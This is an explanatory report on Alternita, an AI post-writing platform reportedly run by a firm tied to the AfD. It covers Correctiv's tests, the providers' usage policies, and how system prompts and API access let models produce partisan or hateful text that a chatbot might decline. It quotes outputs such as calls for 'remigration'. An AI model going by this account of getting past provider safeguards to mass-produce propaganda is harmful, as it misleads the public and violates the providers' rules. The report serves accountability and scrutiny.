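# Alternita, the AfD's AI platform for provocative social media posts

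## What is Alternita, and who is behind it?

Alternita is a web platform that writes social media posts, press releases and graphics in the style of the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a German far-right party. A company tied to the party's national leadership built it. The text comes from AI models that the American firms Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell to other businesses. The German investigative newsroom Correctiv brought the platform to public notice at the start of July 2026 with *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD* ("The AfD's propaganda AI"). Its journalists gained access shortly before the party's national conference in Erfurt, where the tool was due to be presented. They used it to produce posts, some of which called for "remigration", a far-right term for the large-scale removal of people of immigrant origin. They also reported that the tool was already in use on the channels of Alice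 Weidel, one of the party's two leaders.

Almost everything publicly known about Alternita comes from Correctiv's investigation. The Irish Times' *AI software that generates 'rage bait' developed by Germany's far-right AfD* (2026) brought the story to English-speaking readers on 8 July, and six days later Ellerton (2026) summarised it in *Investigation* for the American website TheColu.mn. Both drew on Correctiv, so they don't independently confirm its findings. However, the company behind the platform appeared in an official register years before any journalist wrote about it.

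### The technical terms

A language model is an AI system that writes text in response to instructions. Its maker first trains it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then trains it to follow requests. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These are general-purpose models, so the same one can draft a wedding speech, a letter to the tax office or a campaign slogan.

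Very few organisations could afford to train such a model, but a party can use one without doing so. The three companies sell access through an API (application programming interface), which connects a customer's software to theirs. The customer's software sends text over the internet, the provider's computers run the model on it, and the answer comes back, usually within seconds. The provider normally charges by the amount of text. Users see only the customer's website and branding. A firm with a few programmers can therefore offer a writing tool without owning the model, which is its most expensive part. According to Correctiv, the party's firm built Alternita, and the American companies supply the underlying models.

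A general model writes like a particular organisation largely because of the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software's maker writes once and the software attaches to every request, normally out of the user's sight. A florist's system prompt might ask for cheerful captions of under forty words, while a party's might set out its line on migration and ask for a sharp tone. The same request will produce very different text in the two tools. Whoever writes the system prompt therefore influences every post made with the software.

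Rage bait is content made to provoke anger so that people react to it and share it. The term refers to the content's purpose, regardless of whether it is true or legal. An accurate crime statistic can be rage bait if the post around it is meant to enrage people. The press has applied the label to Alternita. Correctiv uses a harsher word for the platform's output, *Hetze* (roughly "incitement" or "hate-mongering"), which in ordinary German is a moral judgement rather than a legal finding.

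### The AfD in 2026

Conservative opponents of the euro rescue packages founded the AfD in 2013. Erol (2026), in *Der Aufstieg der AfD*, describes the party as a splinter from the centre-right Christian Democrats (CDU) that became a gathering place for right-wing extremists, and attributes much of the change to Björn Höcke, its leading figure in the state of Thuringia. The AfD came second in the February 2025 federal election with 20.8% of the vote. Weidel and Tino Chrupalla were its joint leaders when Alternita became public.

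The AfD, which commissioned Alternita for campaign posts, has since moved from opposition into government in Saxony-Anhalt, the first of Germany's sixteen states it has ever governed. It has no majority in the state parliament, however, and Correctiv's *AfD in Sachsen-Anhalt* (2026) stresses that it cannot simply push its programme through.

The AfD's standing under Germany's constitution is in dispute. The domestic intelligence service, the Verfassungsschutz, watches groups that it believes are working against the democratic order and classifies them by the strength of the evidence. In May 2025 the federal office raised the AfD from a suspected to a confirmed right-wing extremist case. Within days it suspended the new classification while the administrative court in Cologne considered the party's challenge. The court had ruled by spring 2026, and the AfD's parliamentary group in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern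 celebrated the judgment as a slap in the face for the service (AfD Landtagsfraktion MV, *AfD-Fraktionspost*, 2026). That is the party's own account of its case, and the political argument continued. *Zwischen Tarnung und Radikalisierung* (Böhmer, 2026) used leaked party documents to trace how the AfD was preparing for a possible ban: whom it expelled, whom it kept despite its own rules on incompatible memberships, and how it managed its image.

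The Verfassungsschutz bases its assessments of parties largely on what their officials say in public, including on social media. A post that a politician publishes under their own name is that politician's statement, regardless of who or what drafted it. By making sharp wording easier to produce, Alternita can add to the material that the party's opponents rely on.

### Correctiv and its history with the party

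Correctiv is a non-profit newsroom founded in 2014 that depends heavily on donations and grants. It had worked undercover on the AfD before. For its report *Secret plan against Germany* (2024), a reporter checked into a hotel near Potsdam under a false name and filmed in and around the building during a private meeting of far-right activists, donors and AfD politicians. The environmental group Greenpeace contributed photographs and copies of documents. Weidel's personal aide attended the meeting and, by Correctiv's account, boasted that he spoke for the party's board.

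The report set off demonstrations across Germany and may have lost the AfD votes. The party stood at 22% in polls in January 2024 and finished about six points lower at the European election that June. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Die AfD im Jahr 2024* attributes the drop mainly to a series of scandals, including the Potsdam meeting. However, the foundation is close to the CDU, which competes with the AfD for voters, and the drop has many possible causes.

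What people at the meeting proposed is still disputed. One paper published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, rejects as false the claim that they discussed a "master plan" for deporting German citizens. It cites a Berlin regional court decision of 11 December 2024 that allowed a critic to describe that claim in scathing terms. The ruling concerns free expression and does not by itself establish that Correctiv's report was wrong. Still, the dispute is a reason to separate what Correctiv observed from how it characterises those observations.

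That separation is easier with Alternita than it was with Potsdam. The Potsdam story depended on what people said in private and what they meant by it, whereas Alternita is software that produces text and images a journalist can save and show to others. The weakness of the Alternita evidence is that the journalists, who according to Ellerton posed as AfD members, chose what to enter, so the results may not be typical of what real members make with the tool.

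Correctiv has continued to report on the party since. In the autumn it went through hundreds of thousands of leaked emails and documents. Köpsell (2026), writing in *Überblick*, calls this the largest known data leak in the party's history. The documents raise new questions about a donations affair involving Weidel and about links to the extreme right.

### The company

Correctiv attributes the tool to "a company of the AfD federal board". The board is the elected executive that runs the party between conferences. The Irish Times reports that the platform is registered to Hans-Holger Malcomeß, whom it describes as general secretary of the AfD.

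The name matches an entry in the German parliament's lobby register. According to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2022), a firm named Alternita GmbH registered on 3 March 2022, with Malcomeß as managing director and its office at Schillstraße 9 in Berlin, which was then also the address of the AfD's national headquarters. The firm listed "political life, parties" as its field of interest. It declared no clients and no staff who lobbied directly, and it described its activity only as the economic purposes in its articles of association. The entry mentions neither artificial intelligence nor the AfD. By 21 July 2023, the firm was no longer in the active register.

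Malcomeß's title of general secretary comes from a newspaper's description and is less certain than his role at Alternita GmbH. The register, an official document, lists him only as the company's managing director, with no party office. In most German parties that have a general secretary, that person is an elected politician who speaks for the party and directs its campaigns, while the head of the party's headquarters is a senior employee.

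A GmbH is a limited company owned by its shareholders and run by its managing director, who does not have to be a shareholder. "A company of the federal board" could mean that the party holds the shares, that individual board members hold them on its behalf, or that the board controls the firm in some looser way. The lobby register entry lists no shareholders, but every GmbH must file a list of them with the commercial register, which would show who owns the company.

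The party's finances offer only limited evidence about who is behind Alternita. The AfD's *Rechenschaftsbericht für das Jahr 2024*, its annual accounts, shows income of €36.3 million, including €12.8 million from the state and €7.7 million from donations by individuals. Shareholdings brought in €6,013, after nothing the year before, and the party's own business activity brought in nothing. If the party did own Alternita in 2024, it made almost no profit from it, as would be expected of a firm that was still developing a product or that existed to serve the party rather than to earn money. The AfD spent €9.8 million on election campaigns and €8.2 million on general political work. Spending on a modest web platform could be part of either sum without being identifiable, since the summary figures do not name individual suppliers.

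The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, found no AfD stake in any media company in those same accounts (*Beteiligung von Parteien an Medienunternehmen*, 2026). This does not rule out a stake in the firm behind Alternita, because a firm that sells writing software may not count as a media company. It remains unclear who paid to develop the platform and what members pay to use it.

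### What the advertising promises

The platform offers users posts "in five minutes, with your positions, in your style, your branding", as quoted in The Irish Times. Nothing in that line is specific to the AfD or to provocative posts. Ellerton reports that the party's marketing material is more specific about the platform's purpose, which is to help members produce campaign content quickly and to secure a unified political line online.

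The first of these aims addresses a real shortage. A national party has press officers and designers, but a local branch may have one volunteer who runs its Facebook page in the evenings. A language model can draft a post in seconds, so most of the five minutes would go to choosing a draft, correcting it and adding a picture. Such a branch gains less from the speed than from having any professional-looking material at all.

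The second aim, a unified line, fits awkwardly with the slogan's "your positions" and "your style", which suggest that each user speaks in their own voice. Software of this kind can do both, because the system prompt can set the common message and tone while the user adds the topic, name and local logo. How far Alternita works this way depends on its design, but the combination would appeal to any party headquarters that wants to avoid apologising for local politicians' posts.

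Alternita is intended for AfD members. The journalists had to pose as members to get in, which suggests that the platform was not open to the general public.

### From the company's founding to Erfurt

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 November 2021 | Alternita GmbH enters the commercial register |
| 3 March 2022 | The firm joins the parliament's lobby register |
| 21 July 2023 | The lobby register lists it as a former member |
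| Before July 2026 | The tool comes into use on Weidel's channels; exact date unknown |
| Days before 4 July 2026 | Correctiv publishes its investigation |
| 4 and 5 July 2026 | The AfD holds its national conference in Erfurt |
| 8 July 2026 | The Irish Times reports the story |

The company entered the commercial register a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made language models widely known, in November 2022. The early dates therefore show when the firm was founded, but not when work began on the AI platform it now sells. It may have started with another purpose, or with none in particular.

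Weidel's channels are the only reported case of real use. The report describes Alternita as "in use" there, which could mean that her staff use it for every post, for first drafts that they then rewrite, or only for graphics.

Correctiv reported before the Erfurt conference that the party planned to present Alternita there, but whether it did so is also unconfirmed. The conference did shift the balance of power in the party leadership. taz, a left-leaning Berlin daily, reported a triumph for Weidel's camp and called Chrupalla the great loser of the weekend. Schwarzwälder Bote's *AfD-Parteitag in Erfurt* described Weidel as preparing to lead the party alone. Weidel, whose channels were the first known to use Alternita, thus gained a stronger hold on the party, whose board stands behind the platform, according to Correctiv.

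## How does Alternita make a post, and what did it write when journalists tested it?

A user gives Alternita a message or a news article and gets back a finished post in the AfD's style, sometimes with a picture. Correctiv's reporters entered material and saw the resulting posts. The steps in between run on computers belonging to the party's firm and the American providers, so the best guide to them is how programmers normally build such tools.

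### From an article to a draft

Alternita can make a post from a short message. Ellerton quotes Correctiv's summary: "You feed it a message, and out comes ready-made propaganda". The testers also uploaded whole articles, and The Irish Times reports that a few clicks turn a populist article into provocative posts. An article saves the user more work than a message does, because it already contains an event, some names and figures, and often a grievance. Software of this kind normally reduces the document to plain text, dropping the pictures, the layout and sometimes the publisher's name. It can then pass the full text to the model, since current models can process hundreds of thousands of words at once.

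The user also chooses the type of text and can adjust its tone. When the reporters asked for sharper wording, Alternita provided it. Ellerton doesn't say whether they typed that request or picked it from a menu. The difference affects who is responsible, because a built-in setting for provocation would mean the firm had planned for such posts, while an empty text box would leave the choice to the user.

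The software then has to supply the AfD's positions and style. The simplest method is to write the positions into the system prompt, but that text adds to the cost of every request. Builders with a lot of material often store it separately and use retrieval, in which the software searches the collection for relevant passages, such as a manifesto chapter on naturalisation, and adds them to the request. A builder can also pay for extra training on old party posts, known as fine-tuning, to build their style into the model. That would be an odd choice for Alternita, since the firm would have to repeat the training for each provider and whenever it moved to a newer model.

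Correctiv reports that the graphics come in the party's design. Adding the logos and colours doesn't require AI, because software could do it reliably by inserting each new text and picture into a fixed template.

The request that leaves the firm's computers is probably one long text containing the standing instructions, some party material, the article and the user's own wishes. The model generates its reply in small pieces, drawing each from a range of likely continuations, so the same request can produce a different post the next time. If the user wants changes, the software usually resends the earlier exchange with the new instruction at the end, because the model does not store earlier requests. If a user keeps asking for a sharper version, the model is therefore revising a draft it has already sharpened. This may be how the reporters got some of the strongest wording they published.

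Adding a picture takes another step, because image generators usually work from a written description. In many such tools, the software also instructs a language model to describe a picture that fits the post, then sends that description to the image generator. The user may never see the description. Ellerton reports that in one test the platform automatically attached an AI-generated graphic to the text, which fits this design.

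### Which model does which job

Correctiv's reporters reportedly identified the three American suppliers by examining the platform's source code. Part of any website's code runs in the visitor's browser, where anyone with some technical knowledge can read it, and this code can include the names of AI models, for instance in a settings menu. Those names show that the software can use a model, but they are weaker evidence of which model wrote a particular post, since the model is normally chosen on the firm's own server.

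The available accounts do not show which of the three suppliers does which job. Google and OpenAI have long sold image generators to other software firms, whereas Anthropic has concentrated on text and code, so any pictures more likely come from Google or OpenAI, though they could also come from a supplier that Correctiv did not name. Any of the three could plausibly supply the text.

Developers have ordinary reasons to connect one tool to several AI providers. A cheap model can summarise an article before a more expensive one writes the post, and a second provider keeps the service running when the first has an outage. Some tools let users choose the model. But using several providers makes responsibility harder to trace, because the reported evidence does not yet show which company's model, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, wrote any of the published outputs.

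### The tests

Ellerton describes three tests. They differ a good deal in how much the account reveals about what the reporters put in.

| Material supplied | Request | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles about migration | Increasingly provocative wording | Text calling for "immediate and comprehensive remigration" and a "citizenship moratorium" |
| Not stated | Not stated | A post warning of a "rainbow dictatorship", with a picture of a burning rainbow flag |
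| Text from a neo-Nazi publication | New posts based on it | Posts, with no block or error message |

The migration test is the best documented, but its main difficulty is that the source of the word "remigration" is unclear. The word may have been in the uploaded articles, in what the reporters typed, or in the party material that the software adds. A model could also have produced it unprompted as a likely word in an AfD post. The party put the term in its programme for the 2025 federal election, so a tool loaded with AfD positions could easily return it to a user who had never mentioned it.

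If the reporters supplied the word, the test shows that neither the platform nor the model behind it stopped them from using it. If the word came from the system prompt, the party's firm is instructing American models to promote the demand in members' posts. The reporters' request for more provocative wording can explain "immediate and comprehensive", but not, by itself, the choice of policy. The full request the model received would show where the word came from, but an ordinary user normally sees only part of it.

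The "citizenship moratorium" presumably means a halt to granting German citizenship, which is a recognisable policy demand. "Comprehensive remigration" is vaguer. The reported words don't specify whom the post wanted removed, and people who use the term disagree about this. It could mean deporting only people whom a court has ordered to leave, or it could include German citizens with foreign-born parents. A post that doesn't specify can appeal to supporters of either.

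The phrase "rainbow dictatorship" presents public acceptance of gay and transgender people as something imposed by force, a familiar complaint on the right. The post's picture of a burning flag goes further by adding destruction. If Ellerton's word "automatically" is exact, the reporters didn't ask for the burning flag, and the tool made the post more aggressive than they had requested. This would be the clearest case of the software adding unrequested content. But Ellerton's summary could also mean only that the platform put the text and picture together after the reporters had asked for something dramatic.

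The test with neo-Nazi material concerns what Alternita accepts as input rather than what it writes. Ellerton concludes that the AI "is not picky about sources". That is a fair description, but the behaviour has two possible explanations. Alternita may have no list of publications that it rejects, in which case it would treat a neo-Nazi magazine like any other file. Or the model may have received openly extremist text and written posts from it anyway, which would be more serious for the providers. Which explanation applies depends on the passage, because an extremist magazine can also print an ordinary report about municipal budgets, and without the magazine's name the model would have no reason to refuse it. Ellerton names neither the publication nor the article, and doesn't describe the resulting posts.

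The missing block is awkward for the AfD in either case. The party already has the rules on incompatible memberships that Böhmer describes, and a similar list of unwelcome sources would be easy to add to the software. Without such a list, a local branch volunteer could upload an article found online, miss where it came from, and publish a neo-Nazi author's argument under the party's logo.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

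If Alternita returned a call for comprehensive remigration even once, it can produce such posts, however the reporters obtained it. That would also mean that the platform doesn't only produce harmless event notices and that the providers' safeguards don't reliably prevent such posts.

The undercover method strengthens that claim, because the firm took the reporters for members and had no reason to show them a tamer version than its customers use. A demonstration for invited journalists would have been less informative, since the party's staff would have picked the examples. But the reporters were looking for a story about incitement. They chose articles and requests that might produce one, and they decided which results to publish.

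For this reason the tests can't support any estimate of how often the tool writes such things. Ellerton's account gives no total number of tests and mentions no refused request. Suppose the three tests were a random sample of what members ask for and the tool refused none of them. A tool that refuses 63% of requests would still fulfil three in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05. By the usual 95% standard, any refusal rate from zero to 63% would therefore fit the result. Thirty requests without a refusal would lower the upper limit to about 10%. The tests were not a random sample, so even this calculation overstates how much they can show.

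Ellerton's account also doesn't compare Alternita with other tools. To measure what Alternita adds, a tester would send the same articles and requests directly to the providers' models, without the party's instructions. If the results were just as harsh, Alternita would be little more than a convenient template for posts anyone could make with a chatbot. If the plain models refused or wrote something milder, the difference would come from the firm's instructions or settings. A tester could also run the same requests through a tool that another party uses. Each test would need several repetitions because the wording varies between attempts.

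A tester who logs in now might get different posts from those Correctiv got before the Erfurt conference, because the firm can quickly rewrite its system prompt and the providers regularly replace their models. Such a difference wouldn't show that Correctiv had misreported anything. The most useful evidence for later readers would be the saved inputs and outputs, with the time of each request and, if the software displays it, the name of the model.

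Alternita's drafts may differ from what members publish, because a member can soften a draft, discard it or make it worse. Ellerton writes that Alternita posts generally carry no AI label when they appear on social media. Whether that is legal depends on German and European rules. Without a label, outsiders can hardly tell which posts came from Alternita, so it is hard to see how anyone could have checked a large number of them. Ellerton's heading makes the broader claim that the AfD typically does not label AI propaganda, which is easier to check because some AI pictures are recognisable on sight.

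### Weidel's channels and the step to publication

Correctiv and The Irish Times describe Alternita's link to Alice Weidel's channels differently. Correctiv wrote in its announcement of the investigation that her channels "hängen schon daran" (literally "already hang on it"), which in German suggests that they are connected to the software. The Irish Times, citing Correctiv, says in a photo caption that the software is already in use on her channels.

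Social networks let account holders authorise outside software to act for them, and many companies schedule their posts this way. If the reporters saw Weidel's accounts listed as connected inside Alternita, that would be good evidence that someone with control of those accounts had approved the link, but it would not show that any particular post began as an Alternita draft. Some permissions only allow software to read an account, which could help a writing tool imitate the style of earlier posts or identify which drew the most reactions.

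A saved draft inside the platform that matched a post on Weidel's page would support the stronger claim, particularly if the draft came first, and so would a statement from a member of her staff. The Irish Times caption and Correctiv's announcement give the conclusion without the basis for it. The claim is plausible, because a party about to present a new tool to its members would naturally try it on its most prominent account. But accepting it requires more trust in Correctiv than accepting the test results does.

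Markus Beckedahl, who heads the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy, told Correctiv that the platform could become "the command center of a bot army", posting far-right content to social networks once per second. Ellerton quotes this as a warning about what might happen, and none of the three tests involved automatic posting.

Beckedahl's scenario of one post per second, or 86,400 a day, is far from the use that the party advertises. The advertising promises a post in five minutes, which is 300 times slower. According to *Alice Weidel consolidates her leadership of the AfD* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, about 600 delegates voted at the Erfurt conference. To reach Beckedahl's rate, each of them would have to publish 144 posts a day with Alternita.

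People working by hand could not keep that up. It would take software that publishes posts without anyone reading them first, and many accounts, because social networks limit how fast a single account can post. Generating the text would be easy, since language model providers already handle far more than one request per second and short posts cost very little to generate. Beckedahl is therefore right that writing no longer sets the limit. A test of the writing tool can't show whether the party has the accounts or wants to run them this way.

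### The AfD's response and its dispute with Correctiv

Ellerton's article contains no reply from the AfD to the findings, though the party would be in a strong position to give a detailed one. Firms that run such software usually keep records of requests, at least for a time, for billing and troubleshooting. If the reporters had invented a post or typed the most extreme phrases themselves, Alternita's records could show it. The providers may also have some of this information, since they commonly store requests for a limited period to look for abuse.

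The AfD's documented complaints about Correctiv concern other work. On 17 March 2026, the Berlin regional court ruled on the newsroom's Potsdam reporting, and the AfD's parliamentary group took the ruling as a vindication. On 21 April, Frömming, Renner and colleagues called for an end to Correctiv's federal funding and for action against what they regard as false claims, in a Bundestag motion titled *Konsequenzen aus dem Gerichtsurteil zur Correctiv-Berichterstattung ziehen*. The motion names 44 AfD members of parliament.

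The motion is one side's reading of the judgment, written for a political purpose. In a press case, a German court normally rules on the particular statements a claimant has challenged. It decides whether each is a statement of fact, which must be true, or an opinion, which has much wider protection. A newsroom can lose on one sentence while the rest of its report stands, although the loss is serious if the story depended on that sentence. The losing side can usually appeal a regional court's judgment, in Berlin to the Kammergericht, the higher regional court.

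A year after publishing the Potsdam report, and more than a year before the March 2026 judgment, Correctiv told its readers that the report's central findings stood unchallenged. It described the lawsuits and the right-wing narratives around them as a fight over who gets to interpret the meeting.

Correctiv later described the meeting in milder terms. In 2024 it wrote that the participants shared the goal of "forced deportations" on racist criteria, regardless of whether the people concerned were German citizens. In September 2026, six months after the judgment, *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, Correctiv's overview of the debate about banning the party, said the participants had talked about how German citizens with a migration background should also be pushed into leaving the country. Both accounts include citizens among the targets, but the later one describes pressure to leave rather than deportation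 by force. The change may reflect the litigation or just the need to be brief.

On 31 July 2026, about four weeks after the Alternita story, the AfD returned to the subject with written questions to the federal government about public money for CORRECTIV (Renner, Frömming and colleagues, 2026, *Kampf gegen Desinformation sowie Fördermittelverwendung und Bundesförderung von CORRECTIV*). The government must answer such questions, but they don't decide anything. The document suggests that the questions were part of an older campaign, although their timing could look like retaliation for Alternita. It builds on an answer the government gave in the previous parliament, and all eight members named on it had also signed the April motion.

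If Correctiv saved the posts, they are equally good evidence whoever paid the reporters, because public funding can't change what the software returned to a user. The concern behind the funding complaint is still reasonable. Public money could conceivably influence which parties a newsroom looks at most closely, and a state that funds a newsroom that investigates the largest opposition party should expect questions about neutrality.

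The court ruling bears on Alternita a little more, though only indirectly. It concerned a different story and a different kind of evidence, so it can't show whether the Alternita tests were reported accurately. But a reader who thinks Correctiv overstated what happened in Potsdam has reason to be careful where the Alternita story depends on Correctiv's wording. Examples are the word "Hetze", the description of finished propaganda "at the push of a button" (the migration test involved uploading articles and asking for sharper text), and above all the loosely worded claim about Weidel's channels. The quoted outputs call for much less caution, because another newsroom with a member's login could try the same kind of request and see what came back.

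### The leaked emails

Leaked emails and documents from inside the party, which Correctiv began reporting on in the autumn, could provide a different kind of evidence. Alternita is not among the headline subjects of Köpsell's overview. Voter data is the headline subject closest to campaign technology, but the headline findings don't connect it with the platform.

This is weak evidence about what the emails contain. Reporters with a collection that large start with the subjects that promise the biggest stories, and a software contract is easy to overlook. A firm with ties to the party's board would normally leave traces in the board's correspondence, such as invoices, drafts of the system prompt, lists of users or complaints from local branches about posts that went too far. Unlike the tests, such documents could show who ordered the tool, what instructions the models received and how many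 members used it. They would also reach the public through Correctiv, so they would not be confirmation by a second newsroom, but they would contain the party's own words, written without prompting from reporters.

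## Do Google, OpenAI and Anthropic allow this use of their models?

OpenAI forbids customers to mass-produce messages for a political party, so a platform that writes posts for AfD members appears to break OpenAI's rules whatever the posts are about. Anthropic and Google allow ordinary campaigning but restrict hateful and deceptive content. An Alternita post can therefore break one company's rules and comply with another's, and outsiders don't know which company's model wrote it.

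### Political campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), dated 29 October 2025, were in force when Correctiv's reporters tried the platform. They ban political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, keep the same wording.

*Political Campaigning Restrictions*, an OpenAI help article that was already online in June 2026, narrows that ban, which on its face would stop a campaign manager from asking ChatGPT to plan a meeting. OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging", meaning text, sound or images that argue for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, openly or by implication. Campaign staff may still use the models for internal briefings, research summaries and speeches that a person will deliver, but not to create posts, comments or emails at scale or to connect such content to outside distribution tools.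 The restriction applies to every user, including people with no official role in a campaign.

OpenAI suggests that campaigns ask whether they are building "a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging content". That fairly describes Alternita, which turns an article into a party post for any member who uploads one. If the software can publish to Alice Weidel's channels, it would break the rule on distribution tools as well.

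OpenAI does not say how many messages count as "scaled", and a volunteer who drafts one post a week is hardly running a mass campaign. The party's firm could also argue that each member makes one post at a time and reads it before publishing. But OpenAI's customer is the firm, which offers the same workflow to members across the country. OpenAI also does not accept human review as an excuse for messages tailored to individuals or groups.

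OpenAI has never presented the ban as a judgement on particular parties, and the reasons it gave in 2024 and 2026 would apply equally to a Social Democratic version of Alternita. At the start of 2024, it said it didn't yet know how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. In 2026, it said the public and governments need more time to adapt.

OpenAI's rules for such software used to be stricter. According to its policy changelog, it clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, political or otherwise. Until October 2022, developers also needed its approval before launching an application. OpenAI now relies on monitoring after launch, so a firm can launch a tool like Alternita without anyone at OpenAI reviewing it first.

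Anthropic has moved further towards allowing political content. In September 2025 it replaced its blanket ban with limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, dates the new version to 15 September 2025. That version was in force when the Alternita story broke, and it still banned "targeted campaign activities", chiefly the use of personal data to aim messages at individual voters.

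In July, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* barred both deception and voter targeting. The present version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, no longer has a clause on voter targeting. Its election rules mainly prohibit false information about candidates, parties and voting, fake statements by real politicians, attempts to suppress turnout, and automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. The change matters little for Alternita, since none of the reported tests involved targeting particular voters.

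Google's main rules are in its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. The December 2024 version has no general ban on campaigning, but it prohibits deliberately misleading claims about democratic processes. Google may have changed the wording before July 2026, so the comparison is less certain than for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google's policy covers both the Gemini app and the API, but the two products behave differently. Before the 2024 elections, Google announced that its consumer chatbot would decline many election questions and refer users to its search engine. This restriction applied only to the app and didn't forbid developers from using the API to write about elections. Google also lets API customers adjust some content filters, but the same uses remain prohibited.

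### Hateful content

OpenAI has the narrowest written rule on hate of the three companies. It prohibits threats, harassment, defamation and violence, "including hate-based violence", but has no separate ban on hateful speech. The wording was the same in July. A post that insults a minority without threatening anyone or singling out a person could fall outside all of these prohibitions.

Anthropic's policy is broader. It forbids customers to promote "hateful behavior" or discrimination on grounds that include ethnicity, religion, national origin and sexual orientation. It also prohibits "conspiratorial narratives" aimed at a particular group, and the July version had nearly the same clause. Google's 2024 policy has the most direct wording of the three, banning content that facilitates hatred or hate speech. None of the companies defines these terms precisely enough to determine whether a borderline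 political slogan is allowed.

The post from Correctiv's migration test used the phrase "comprehensive remigration" without saying who it would cover. Anthropic's ban on promoting discrimination would plainly apply if the phrase included German citizens, but not if it meant only enforcing existing law, so a moderator would have to decide which meaning applied.

### Deception and the disclosure of AI use

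Ellerton reports that Alternita posts generally appear without an AI label. None of the three companies clearly requires one on an ordinary political post. Anthropic requires chatbots that talk to the public to identify themselves as AI, but this doesn't cover Facebook posts. Anthropic's rule on undisclosed synthetic media concerns content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, authority, campaign or news outlet, not AI-written text that a party branch publishes under its own name.

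OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists "deception about the origin of AI-generated content" among the uses the company acts against. Google's policy similarly prohibits claiming that a person alone made the content, if the aim is to deceive. Both rules would cover a politician who explicitly claimed that an AI picture was a photograph. It is much less clear whether posting the picture without disclosing that AI made it counts as deception.

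Whether members disclose their party affiliation could matter more than the missing label. Readers know whose line it is when members post Alternita's texts openly as AfD members, but if hundreds of them posted the same line as unaffiliated citizens, it would look like spontaneous agreement. Anthropic now forbids customers to use "ostensibly independent" accounts to hide a common source, and OpenAI prohibits "astroturfed activity", its term for faked grassroots support. There is no evidence that Alternita's users do this.

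OpenAI also marks its images, which could help identify the supplier of Alternita's pictures. In 2026 OpenAI began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, to images made through ChatGPT or the API, and it previewed a public tool that detects the mark. Anyone with the original picture of the burning rainbow flag could upload it to the tool, and a detected watermark would show that OpenAI's generator made it. A negative result would prove little, because the picture might predate the watermarks or come from another company.

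### The rules applied to a press release and the "rainbow dictatorship" post

A local AfD branch might ask Alternita for a press release announcing its candidate for mayor and a public meeting on Thursday. An accurate release that carries the party's name differs from the post in Correctiv's test that warned of a "rainbow dictatorship" beside a burning flag.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (2024 wording) |
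| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press release | Probably breaks the campaign rule if a tool produces such texts for the whole party | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Rainbow dictatorship" post | Probably breaks the campaign rule; breach of the rules on violence and harassment doubtful | Disputed, under the clauses on hateful behaviour and conspiratorial narratives | Disputed, under the ban on hate speech |

Whether OpenAI allows Alternita's press releases is less clear than the table can show. OpenAI lets campaigns use ChatGPT for "everyday writing", which covers a press officer tidying up one announcement. Press releases appear on neither its list of permitted examples nor its list of prohibited ones. Alternita's use is more doubtful because the platform can produce the same kind of text for every AfD branch in Germany, and because an announcement that praises a candidate is advocacy even if the tone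 is mild.

OpenAI's campaign rule is easier to apply to the "rainbow dictatorship" post than its rules on violence and harassment. The post attacks an opposing political position in the AfD's style, so it is implied advocacy for the party. OpenAI could act on the post without deciding whether it is hateful.

Anthropic and Google would have to decide that. A defender of the post would say that it criticises a political programme, and that people on all sides call governments dictatorships. But the rainbow flag represents gay and transgender people as well as a set of policies, and burning it suggests hostility to both. The conspiracy clause in Anthropic's policy may provide a stronger case against the post if the full text claimed that a minority secretly rules the country. The published phrase alone doesn't make that claim.

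### Why a model may write for a business what a chatbot would decline

ChatGPT runs with OpenAI's own standing instructions and defaults. OpenAI wants it to be objective by default, "with the user in control", but a user who asks for a one-sided speech may well get one.

A business that connects through the API supplies its own system prompt. The provider trains its models to give these instructions considerable weight, because a bank wants an assistant that discusses only banking, and a debating club wants one that argues whichever side it is given. If the system prompt describes the model's job as writing for a party's press office, the model treats partisan requests as routine, even those that might have received a balanced answer in the chatbot.

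Providers also train their models to refuse some requests regardless of who the customer is. This works best when the wording itself is clearly harmful, as with a threat against a named person. Harsh political language is harder to judge, since a novelist or a teacher preparing a lesson on propaganda might ask for the same paragraph. The phrase "rainbow dictatorship" contains no slur or call for violence, so a model could easily treat it as opinion.

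The providers' written rules still apply when a business connects to their models. Anthropic applies its policy to developers who use the API and to the people who use those developers' products. OpenAI has had a single set of policies for all its products since October 2025. A request that breaks the rules in ChatGPT also breaks them in Alternita, even if the model is more likely to answer it there. Ellerton says a third-party platform is bypassing the providers' security barriers, which is partly right about how the models behave.

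The provider also sees only the request and the text it returns. It doesn't learn whether a member published the draft, on which account or with what label, and the rules on hidden sponsorship and fake supporters depend on those facts. Some customers buy access through a cloud company, which puts another business between them and the maker of the model.

This excuse is weaker when a provider looks at an entire account, because a few thousand requests with the same party instructions attached would make Alternita's purpose obvious. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that OpenAI said in 2023 it was developing software to flag requests for large volumes of campaign text. Such software should detect Alternita more easily than it would detect a single person using a chatbot.

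### How often models agree to write such text

Early checks found OpenAI's campaign ban easy to break in the public chatbot. The Washington Post got ChatGPT to write campaign messages in 2023, according to Engadget. The Mozilla Foundation repeated the exercise after OpenAI restated the ban in 2024. Its testers used an ordinary paid subscription and produced personalised advertisements for the American election in about five minutes. They concluded that OpenAI did not appear to enforce its policies. Neither check used a party's system prompt or needed a special business connection.

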